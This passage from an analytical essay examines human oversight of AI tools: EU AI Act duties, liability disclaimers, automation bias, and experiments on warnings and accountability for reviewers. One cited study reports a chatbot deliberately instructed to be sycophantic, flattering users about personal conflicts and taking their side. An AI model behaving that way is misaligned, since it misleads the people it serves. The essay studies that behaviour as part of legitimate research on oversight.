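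A tendency towards low risk tiers is plausible where companies classify their own systems and seldom hear from a regulator, but this prediction is weaker. It combines laboratory evidence about stereotypes with the record of a law that left employers to decide, without a classifier, whether it applied. Under close supervision, the tendency could disappear or reverse. Predictions based on alert fatigue are weaker still, unless companies start sending their officers hundreds of warnings.

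The test described earlier, in which reviewers see the same file with opposite suggestions, could also show whether reviewers favour low tiers. An employer would run it on its own staff and on outside lawyers with no stake in the outcome. If the staff disputed suggestions of "high" more often than the lawyers did, and suggestions of "limited" less often, the company's interest would be a likely cause.

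## What liability disclaimers say, what they can shift, and whether they make people check

The small print under the tier suggested to the compliance officer could be an accuracy warning (the output may be wrong), a not-advice notice (the output is not professional advice), or a responsibility statement (she is responsible for the decision). Suppliers often combine them, but only the accuracy warning gives her a reason to doubt the suggested tier. She could accept full responsibility for a "limited risk" classification without suspecting that the classifier often gets that tier wrong.

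### The wording on real tools

The European Commission's *Legal notice* covers the website that hosts its Compliance Checker. The Commission gives an accuracy warning that the information there is "not necessarily comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date", and says it is "not professional or legal advice". It also "accepts no responsibility or liability whatsoever" for the information, but this is not quite a responsibility statement because it doesn't say who is responsible for mistakes.

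The Czech Telecommunication Office says on *Calculator*, its web page about the checker, that the results are not an official position of the European Commission, and recommends showing them to a lawyer before acting on them. But the Commission calls the tool "official" on its landing page, *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, and then mentions that it is still a beta version. An officer could easily remember the word "official" and never open the legal notice.

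The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, recommends that users of its unofficial *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* seek professional legal advice. It also publishes a list of corrections to the tool, which is more useful to a reviewer. Until April 2025, the tool treated authorised representatives, who act in the EU for providers based elsewhere, as providers. An earlier bug kept deployers, the organisations that use a system, from seeing their duties. The page also gives the top fixed fine for prohibited practices as €40 million, a figure from the European Parliament's negotiating position, but the Act sets it at €35 million. An accuracy warning wouldn't have helped anyone find these errors, although it covers all of them.

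ORTEC, a planning software supplier, clearly assigns responsibility to the user in its *Disclaimer*: "You, as the professional end-user, are fully responsible for verifying AI-generated output". The user must also verify legal compliance, including with the AI Act. ORTEC's product is not a risk classifier, but the text under the officer's result is much the same.

### Duties that a disclaimer leaves in place

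Suppose the officer's company develops its own CV-scoring software and wrongly files it as minimal-risk. Once the high-risk duties apply, the company will be breaking the AI Act. The Act places duties on providers and deployers, and the responsibility statement that the classifier's supplier puts under the result can't remove them. The statement matters mainly if the company later tries to recover its losses from the supplier.

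The "you" in the disclaimer may not mean the officer either, since in a contract between two companies it normally means the customer. When asked how employees and companies share responsibility for errors in using AI, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, said that liability is a matter of civil law, not regulation. Whether the officer owes her employer anything for a careless confirmation therefore depends on employment law and her contract. She may still think the disclaimer refers to her personally.

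Article 26 makes deployers of high-risk systems responsible for assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and for supporting them. An employer can't meet this duty by telling an untrained recruiter that the decision is the recruiter's own.

Article 14 places the awareness duty on providers, although employers control the workload, training and staffing that contribute to automation bias. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that Article 26 should require deployers to raise awareness too, as far as they control those causes. This interpretation is plausible but not certain, because Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

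Laux and Ruschemeier also expect some providers to treat the awareness duty as a duty to notify, which they could meet by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 demands effective oversight, and they think that demand is meaningless if a company never checks whether its measures raise awareness. If they are right, a provider that relied on a general warning would need some evidence that it works, so the experiments described below matter legally.

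An authority would still struggle to prove a breach. One wrong decision can't establish automation bias, so experts would have to examine many decisions, along with time stamps and working conditions. They might also disagree about which decisions were wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a provider promises that its hiring software will select every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. An overseer who accepts this result may have deferred to the software, or may have judged that the process was fair despite the ratio.

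The awareness duty could also encourage providers to make overseers too suspicious. A provider can easily add doubts about every output, but the deployer and the people affected suffer the consequences when an overseer rejects a good one. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law may be intended to tolerate such errors for the sake of human autonomy. That seems defensible for a prison sentence, but less so for a cancer scan, where a human mistake can kill the patient just as a software mistake can.

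Finally, they see a gap in the exemption from the high-risk tier. A company can claim the exemption for software that only supports a human decision, without considering whether people will defer to the software, and Article 14 then doesn't apply. They propose that providers be required to check the safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption. The Commission's later draft guidelines close part of the gap by treating a specific recommendation as more than preparation for a decision, but companies still assess for themselves whether their software is exempt.

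### A score can already be the decision

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this restriction by stating that a person makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of this argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. An applicant who was refused a loan by a bank asked SCHUFA for information about the score. If the score had been only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would have had no automated decision to explain, and the bank couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether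 to enter into a contract. Here, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

Laux and Ruschemeier stress that the Court looked at the whole lending process, not just at who had formal responsibility. In their reading, a decision can count as automated even if the person in charge has real power to decide otherwise. This could therefore be true even if the provider and deployer had met their oversight duties under the AI Act and the staff were fully aware of automation bias.

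The ruling doesn't cover the officer's classifier, because it sorts software and the GDPR protects people. The ruling could well cover the CV scores. If recruiters turn down nearly everyone with a low score, a court might find that the score was the decision, despite a notice under each score that the recruiter decides.

Under this ruling, a high agreement rate could count against a company even if its recruiters' reviews were real, although the rate doesn't prove that a review was a rubber stamp. The company would then want other evidence, such as written reasons, that its recruiters had assessed applicants for themselves.

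### Liability that suppliers can't exclude

The European Commission says at the end of its legal notice that it isn't excluding any liability that applicable national law forbids it to exclude. How much liability a supplier can exclude depends on who suffers the loss and what kind of loss it is.

For some kinds of harm, the EU's new Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person. It makes them liable for harm from defective products even if nobody proves negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The 1985 directive it replaces already had such a rule on contracts, but lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. According to the new directive's preamble, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The new rules apply to products that companies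 put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so as of 5 December they don't yet cover any products.

The directive could help a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software, but not the officer's company. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, lost or corrupted personal data, or damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. That excludes a fine for a wrong risk tier and an unfair rejection by CV software. Suppliers of AI risk classifiers are therefore much freer to disclaim liability than suppliers of medical software, within the limits of national contract law.

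Courts outside the EU have also held companies and professionals responsible for false AI output, regardless of how the tool was labelled. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) describe two kinds of case in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people respond to plausible but false AI output. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In the other cases, courts punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented, which the courts treated as failures to verify rather than excusable errors by a tool.

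The officer is more like the lawyers than the airline's customer, because she uses the tool professionally and passes the result on under her own name. The lawyers were responsible for their filings with or without a disclaimer, yet they did not check. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 cases of invented material in legal proceedings, though not all of them involved lawyers. The database can't show how many people knew they were responsible and checked for that reason.

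Advertising can also undermine a disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues note that when a company promotes its tool as reliable, it invites people to treat the output as already checked. American regulators fined DoNotPay $193,000 for claiming without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

Under US law, software that supports clinicians' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A supplier can't meet this condition by adding a disclaimer such as "the clinician decides" to an unexplained score. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the conditions, argued in 2022 guidance that clinicians may not have time for such a review when a decision is urgent.

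In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the reasons can therefore help take software out of the regulated category. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a recruiter's presence alone can't do this. But the FDA's condition, like Article 14, concerns what a person is able to do, not whether anyone does it.

### Accuracy warnings in experiments

Bo and colleagues tested an accuracy warning in the experiment where 400 people estimated the number of beans in a jar and answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". About half of the advice was bad.

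The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the bean jar, it counts only those who adopted the advice almost entirely. The last column divides the first rate by the second, so a value of 1 would mean people followed good and bad advice equally often.

| Task and group | Followed helpful advice | Followed harmful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
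| Logic, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Bean jar, no disclaimer | 47% | 32% | 1.45 |
| Bean jar, disclaimer | 39% | 21% | 1.91 |

On the logic questions, people with the disclaimer followed harmful advice less often and helpful advice slightly more often. The improvement in the ratio was only just statistically significant. The researchers tested this ratio twelve times, across three kinds of intervention, two tasks and several cut-offs, and didn't correct for the number of tests, so one result like this could easily be luck.

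In the bean task, people with the disclaimer followed less of both the good and the bad advice. The ratio rose, but not significantly, and when the researchers counted anyone who went more than halfway towards the advice as following it, the ratio barely changed, from 1.32 without the disclaimer to 1.38 with it. The disclaimer seems to have made people more cautious in general, without clearly helping them tell good advice from bad.

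General caution did little harm here because so much of the advice was bad, but it could do a lot of harm with a good tool. Take the earlier example of a tool that is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer who is right 70 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, they disagree in 285 where the tool is right and 35 where the reviewer is right. Suppose a disclaimer had the same effect as in the bean task, so that she followed right suggestions 8 percentage points less often and wrong ones 11 points less often. She would reject about 23 more right suggestions and only 4 more wrong ones. (The 8-point fall in the experiment could itself be due to chance, so this illustrates a risk and doesn't predict a result.)

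A classroom study by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, had a similar problem. In spring 2024, they gave computer science students in Canada an AI tutor for an assignment. The students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The researchers instructed some students' tutors to end each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

The tutor often misled the students, whose scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 while their confidence rose. Scores fell by 0.05 with the reminder and 0.14 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that reminders reduce overreliance and recommend them as an inexpensive measure. But when most advice is bad, anything that makes people reluctant to change their answers will protect their scores. Students with the reminder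 did make slightly fewer changes, though that difference could be due to chance. The study can't show whether they would also have ignored good advice.

Students who saw the reminder also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. This is encouraging because they may have been explaining their own reasoning or questioning the tutor's, which would be better than simply refusing to change an answer. *Mind Over Machine* (Schneider and Kharlamova, 2025), a pilot study, similarly found that people took longer and did more to regulate their own thinking when ChatGPT's disclaimer was more prominent. But neither longer messages nor longer response times show that anyone found an error.

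The familiar warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" had no visible effect on medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). In the study, 186 students chose between two diagnoses for each of three ambiguous cases, then saw an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. They switched in 15.9 per cent of cases with the warning and 15.3 per cent without it.

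The title overstates the evidence. The students rarely took the advice anyway, so the warning had little room to reduce switching. The result is also consistent with the warning having halved or doubled the odds of a switch. Because the cases supported both diagnoses, a switch was not necessarily a mistake. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60 per cent of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of the others. That difference also fell just short of significance, but it would fit the longer messages in the classroom.

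### Less trust in the tool, but not clearly less influence

An accuracy warning can change what people think of a tool without changing what they do. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, so it flattered people and took their side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation.

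One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the most severe also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. People who saw either of the more explicit banners trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective. But they were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

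The changes in trust were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The results are compatible with the explicit banners having reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.19 or 0.20, so the study doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one on trust. The claim that perceptions changed and influence did not is plausible, but less certain than the title suggests.

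The same gap may exist between planning to check and checking. Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed screenshots of an AI chat to 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Half of the screenshots had a caution and generic source labels under the answer. People who saw these additions reported a stronger intention to verify the information (an average of 4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41), but about the same intention to rely on the answer. More of them opened a panel of source information (42 per cent, compared with 27 per cent), but this difference could be due to chance, and opening the panel doesn't show that they verified the answer.

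Not-advice notices have received even less study. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people who read short texts about money, health and AI, some of which carried notices such as "This is general information, not medical advice". People trusted the health texts most and reported that the notices had moderately influenced them. However, they rated this influence at 3.12 out of 5 even for texts with no notice, compared with 3.40 for the most influential format. They evidently couldn't report a notice's effect accurately, so the survey is weak evidence of whether notices work. One participant's comment suggests that notices could backfire, because the disclaimer had made the AI seem aware of its limitations and so increased the participant's confidence in it.

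### From doubt to a corrected tier

To correct a wrong tier, the officer must doubt it, check it, find the error and then change the tier. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues call these steps scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but by their count only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell which step went wrong.

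A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the officer doubts half of the wrong tiers she sees and checks 60 per cent of those she doubts. She finds the error in 31 per cent of her checks, the share of rule-based errors that the online workers caught when they reviewed emissions figures. She then changes the tier in 90 per cent of the cases where she finds an error. Her catch rate is

0.50 × 0.60 × 0.31 × 0.90 = 8.4%

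If an accuracy warning made her doubt every tier, her catch rate would double to about 17 per cent. If it also made her check every tier, she would still catch only 28 per cent of the errors, because she doesn't know the rules well enough to find the rest. These inputs are invented or borrowed from a different task, but a warning can't replace legal training or access to a lawyer.

A warning on every result also gives her no information about which tiers to doubt, and seeing the same sentence forty times may cause alert fatigue. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this risk for fixed disclaimers. Each of their participants saw only four pieces of advice, so the experiments may overstate a disclaimer's effect after months of use.

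Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. The officer's classifier could do the same with a message such as "This tool often misses profiling in recruitment software. Does yours score applicants?" The message would help her both doubt the result and check it, because it tells her which fact to look for.

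Suppliers already have some idea of where to place such messages. The Future of Life Institute cites a study by appliedAI of 106 company AI systems, which classed 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk. The other 40 per cent were unclear, and most of these were in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. A classifier could show a warning in these areas and none for spam filters. But people may take the lack of a warning as reassurance, as the mammogram readers apparently did when the software marked nothing.

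### The untested responsibility statement

No published experiment seems to have tested whether telling people "you are responsible for the decision" makes them check more carefully. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table tests this, and neither do the other experiments described here. Bo and colleagues' reminder to "verify this information" comes closest, but it doesn't say who will be held responsible for an error.

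We can't assume that the results for accuracy warnings apply to responsibility statements. A responsibility statement might work better because it gives the officer a personal reason to check, or worse because it doesn't suggest that the tool can be wrong. She may even read it as a legal formality that tells her little about the tier. In the classroom study, one student wanted a guarantee that the tutor would be responsible for any mistakes, and others trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it. An employer that buys a classifier and tells staff to use it gives a similar sign of approval, which a disclaimer may not outweigh.

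Reading on a screen that she is responsible is also different from knowing that a colleague will ask her next week to explain a particular tier. The next section examines the effects of that kind of accountability.

Researchers could test whether disclaimers make people check by giving three groups of compliance officers the same classifier and the same seeded errors. One group would see no disclaimer, another an accuracy warning and the third a responsibility statement. Researchers would need to measure both how often officers catch wrong tiers and how often they override correct ones. To reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 20 to 30 per cent, they would need roughly 300 reviews of wrong tiers in each group. At four errors per officer, that means at least 75 officers per group, which is more than most companies employ but feasible for a regulator or a large supplier.

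## How being held responsible changes the care reviewers take

According to the disclaimer under her result, the compliance officer is responsible for the tier, but perhaps nobody will ever ask her about it. Psychologists use "accountability" for a stronger condition, in which people expect to explain their decisions to someone who can reward or punish them. In experiments, this expectation has sometimes reduced automation bias, depending on what people had to answer for.

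### Answering for accuracy

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flying task like the one in Skitka's NASA report. They told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Having to answer for speed or steering did not reduce these errors. The group's earlier paper, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), also found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance.

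An officer whose manager asks only how many files she has closed is in much the same position as the students who were held accountable for speed. She is accountable, but she can answer her manager without knowing whether the risk tiers are right.

Mosier and colleagues tried to impose accountability on professional pilots, but it had no significant effect. Pilots already answer for their flying every working day, so an experimenter's questions may have added little. Afterwards, the researchers found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

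In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

Students in the flying task could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, so those who tried harder would catch more of its mistakes. The officer has no such quick way to check whether her CV software profiles applicants. If she doesn't know the legal definition, having to explain herself may only make her more anxious.

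### What to answer for, and to whom

Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) sets out when accountability makes people think harder. It works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and have a legitimate reason to ask. When people know the audience's views, they tend to say what it wants to hear. If they have already committed themselves to an opinion, they look for reasons why they were right.

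An officer who learns of an audit after she has confirmed forty risk tiers will probably spend her time defending them. It also matters who she answers to, because that may be a product director who obviously wants a "limited" rating. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountable managers sometimes emphasised the information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

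Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer for its results. Laboratory studies have mostly favoured process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock review that evidence but think it has gaps, especially about relationships between employees and the people they answer to.

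*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports more mixed results from a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing knowledge that helped others forecast. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone, and better knowledge sharing than outcome accountability alone.

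Unlike forecasters, who find out whether they were right when the event happens or doesn't, the officer may never know whether she was right. Her employer therefore can't hold her accountable for outcomes unless it plants errors or has somebody re-examine her files. Otherwise it can only ask how she reached each tier. A chapter on intelligence analysis from the US National Academies warns that accountability "is no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled field trials, because the unwanted effects could outweigh the benefits.

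### Telling physicians that they are responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) came closer to testing a responsibility statement than the disclaimer experiments did. Liu and Wu gave 96 Chinese physicians ten written cases. For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's advice and, if it differed from theirs, decided whether to change their answer. Before starting, they read a statement about who was responsible, and a prompt repeated the message during each case.

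| Group | Responsibility | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No allocation | 59.2% |
| Full | The physician alone | 59.6% |
| Equal | Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Dynamic | Reminders of accountability when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but with 24 physicians in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. The experiment also did not measure how carefully the physicians checked.

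The dynamic reminders helped, but it is hard to say how, because the main results don't separate cases where ChatGPT was right from cases where it was wrong. Physicians in that group changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so they may have accepted more good advice without getting better at resisting bad advice. But the equal-responsibility group also changed more diagnoses and seemed to do worse. Liu and Wu also warn that alert fatigue could weaken the reminders over time.

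A hiring study had a similar result for full responsibility. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, stressing to users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), an experiment due to run until December 2027, examines whether people rely less on an AI forecasting tool when they are accountable for its errors.

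### When an override is worth the risk

A simple model helps to explain why a statement of full responsibility might do so little. Suppose the officer thinks there is a probability p that the suggested tier is wrong. Let A be the penalty for wrongly agreeing with the tool, D the penalty for wrongly disagreeing with it, and k the effort of an override. If she confirms the tier, her expected loss is pA. If she overrides it, her expected loss is (1 − p)D + k. Overriding is better for her if

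p > (D + k) ÷ (A + D)

The table shows how this threshold changes with the penalties, in arbitrary units.

| | A | D | k | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| Both penalties tripled | 30 | 30 | 1 | 52% |
| Only A tripled | 30 | 10 | 1 | 28% |
| Only D tripled | 10 | 30 | 1 | 78% |

Threatening the officer with worse consequences for any mistake barely changes her choice. Her threshold for overriding the tier is D ÷ (A + D) plus k ÷ (A + D), and the threat shrinks only the second part. If the two penalties are equal, even a severe threat will not make her override a tier that she thinks is more likely right than wrong.

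A general threat could still make her look harder before she decides. Suppose that her tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and that a check always reveals whether it is. If she confirms everything without checking, she expects to lose 0.10 × 10 = 1 per file. If she checks, she avoids that loss but overrides the tool in one file out of ten, which adds an average loss of 0.1 per file. Checking is therefore worthwhile if she counts the work involved as a loss of less than 0.9 per file. If both penalties triple, the limit rises to 2.9, so she would accept a check that takes three times as much work.

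But even with tripled penalties, the limit would be only 0.29 for a tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. It would also fall from 2.9 to about 0.9 if her checks found only 31 per cent of the tool's mistakes, which is the share of rule-based errors that the online workers caught in the emissions experiment. Accountability therefore gives reviewers the least reason to check when the tool is rarely wrong or when they don't know the rules.

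Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a related result for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work out their own. A rational person who knows both chances of being right accepts the AI's answer if

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where λ is the effort of working out the answer, γ the reward for being right and β the penalty for being wrong. If λ is 1 and γ and β are both 10, the last term is 5 per cent. The person will then defer to an AI that is up to five percentage points less accurate than they are, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the work.

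The researchers tried to offset this with a bonus for people who chose to solve a problem themselves and got it right. They had 180 people classify 30 distorted images with AI advice, under one of three payment schemes with the same maximum of £1.80. One group earned 6p for every right answer. Another earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus for each image they classified correctly without the AI. The third also earned 3p, but its bonus was 6p and was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

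The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and made the final answers more accurate. When the bonus applied to every image, some people sacrificed accuracy to earn the money. An employer that rewarded officers for every independent answer might have the same problem. Targeting the bonus would require a classifier that can flag when it is likely to be wrong, and somebody would have to know the right tier before the bonus could be paid. Holstein and colleagues also cite research showing that performance pay improves quality only when extra effort produces better work.

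### What the threshold leaves out

A is an expected penalty, so it depends on how likely a mistake is to be discovered. Suppose the officer would face a penalty of 50 if an authority discovered that she had confirmed a tier that was too low, but the chance of discovery is only 1 in 20. A is then 2.5. If she wrongly raises a tier, the product team will certainly notice and complain, which is equivalent to a penalty of 5. With k still at 1, she needs to be 80 per cent sure that the tool is wrong before she overrides it. If audits tripled the chance of discovery, the threshold would fall to 48 per cent, even with the penalty for confirming a low tier still at 50.

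The model also takes p as given, but in practice the officer has to estimate it, and she may find it easier to believe that the tool is right when she wants to go home. She may also care about the applicants whatever happens to her, and she can ask a lawyer instead of choosing between two buttons. A correct override can also hurt her if the product team resents it.

The model also does not distinguish between raising a risk tier and lowering it. Colleagues will complain if a reviewer wrongly raises a tier, but an authority is more likely to punish her for wrongly lowering one. Research on medical malpractice shows how much this difference can matter.

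### What mock jurors punish

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the system recommended standard care, participants blamed physicians less for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect physicians from blame. Tobia and colleagues conclude that American liability law is unlikely to discourage physicians from using these tools and may even encourage them to do so.

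Everyone in the experiment was judging a case that had already gone wrong, so the results don't necessarily mean that a physician is safest agreeing with the AI. Stremitzer told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because they could prevent the harm. An unharmed patient has little reason to sue. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now it is safest to use AI to confirm one's own judgement, but that jurors may come to see following it as the reasonable choice.

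Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested a situation closer to the officer's. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, participants sided with the patient half the time, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* reports that they did so 72.9 per cent of the time when the AI had found the bleed. Bernstein told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

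The two figures apply to different AI suggestions, so reading them as the penalties for wrongly agreeing and wrongly disagreeing does not show that radiologists should defer. Suppose the radiologist's penalty for a missed bleed is 50 if the AI said "clear" and 73 if it said "bleed", and the penalty for a needless follow-up scan is 5, an invented figure. If we ignore effort, the thresholds are as follows.

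| The AI's result | Wrongly agreeing (A) | Wrongly disagreeing (D) | The radiologist overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| Bleed | 5 | 73 | 94% |

A radiologist who wanted only to avoid blame would dismiss very few of the AI's flags but overrule many of its clear results. She would report a bleed if she thought there was a 9 per cent chance of one after the AI cleared the scan, or a 6 per cent chance after the AI flagged it. Fear of lawsuits would then lead to more false alarms in both cases, which is a different problem from deference to the AI.

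Something similar might happen to the officer if an authority ever examined her records. Confirming a wrong "limited" would look like an ordinary mistake that the software had also made. Changing "high" to "limited" would look much worse, because the log would show that she had dismissed a warning. Fear of having to explain such an entry could partly offset her company's interest in low tiers.

Mock jurors also give credit for visible effort. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about another radiologist who missed an abnormality. Nearly 75 per cent found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it twice, though the mistake and the harm were the same. A hospital could respond by giving radiologists time for a real second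 reading, or by adding a second confirmation button that they press without rereading the scan.

Participants in Bernstein's study also blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. In the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third, because knowing the rate gave participants a reason to see the miss as understandable.

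These percentages are not the odds of losing a lawsuit, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, and many claims never reach a jury. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a reply to Tobia and colleagues, adds that liability is likely to influence the hospitals that adopt AI tools and the developers who create them, as well as physicians.

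### Why suppliers keep weak alerts switched on

Suppliers of prescribing software have their own reason to be cautious about removing warnings, because a patient who is later harmed may sue. The burden of keeping a useless warning falls on clinicians, who have to dismiss it thousands of times.

Suppose a supplier, which doesn't have to read the alerts, regards one missing warning as 1,000 times as bad as one needless warning. It will keep any alert that is right more than about 0.1 per cent of the time. Clinicians who have to read the alerts and put the ratio at 20 would want to remove any that are right less than about 5 per cent of the time.

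Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) point out in *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk* that this caution can increase physicians' legal risk, since they may have to explain in court why they ignored or switched off a warning. The American Medical Association notes in *The hidden dangers of EHR pop-up fatigue* that hospital software can record every click and how long a physician spends on a page. A patient's lawyer could use that log to show that the physician dismissed the relevant alert within a second. The log would also show how many false alarms came before it, but a jury might find that less persuasive.

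In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), Ridgely and Greenberg argue that drug-interaction warning software may increase clinicians' liability without making patients safer, a result they call perverse. They want a list of the interactions that deserve a warning, which suppliers have not produced. Suppliers may also overestimate their legal risk, since more selective warnings would not necessarily expose them to much litigation.

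A supplier of AI risk classifiers could protect itself in the same way, by adding "possible high risk, please check" to every result that isn't certain. It could then say it had warned the officer about any mistake, although she couldn't have told the important warnings from the rest.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person who operates an automated system can take most of the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

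One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. When the aircraft's angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning returned whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the right action. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

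Elish traces part of the blame to certification rules. Under American rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself causes an accident, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A classifier with a confirm button is similar, because the supplier has said that the output is only advice. When somebody acts on a wrong tier, the mistake counts as the officer's.

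In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief still suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

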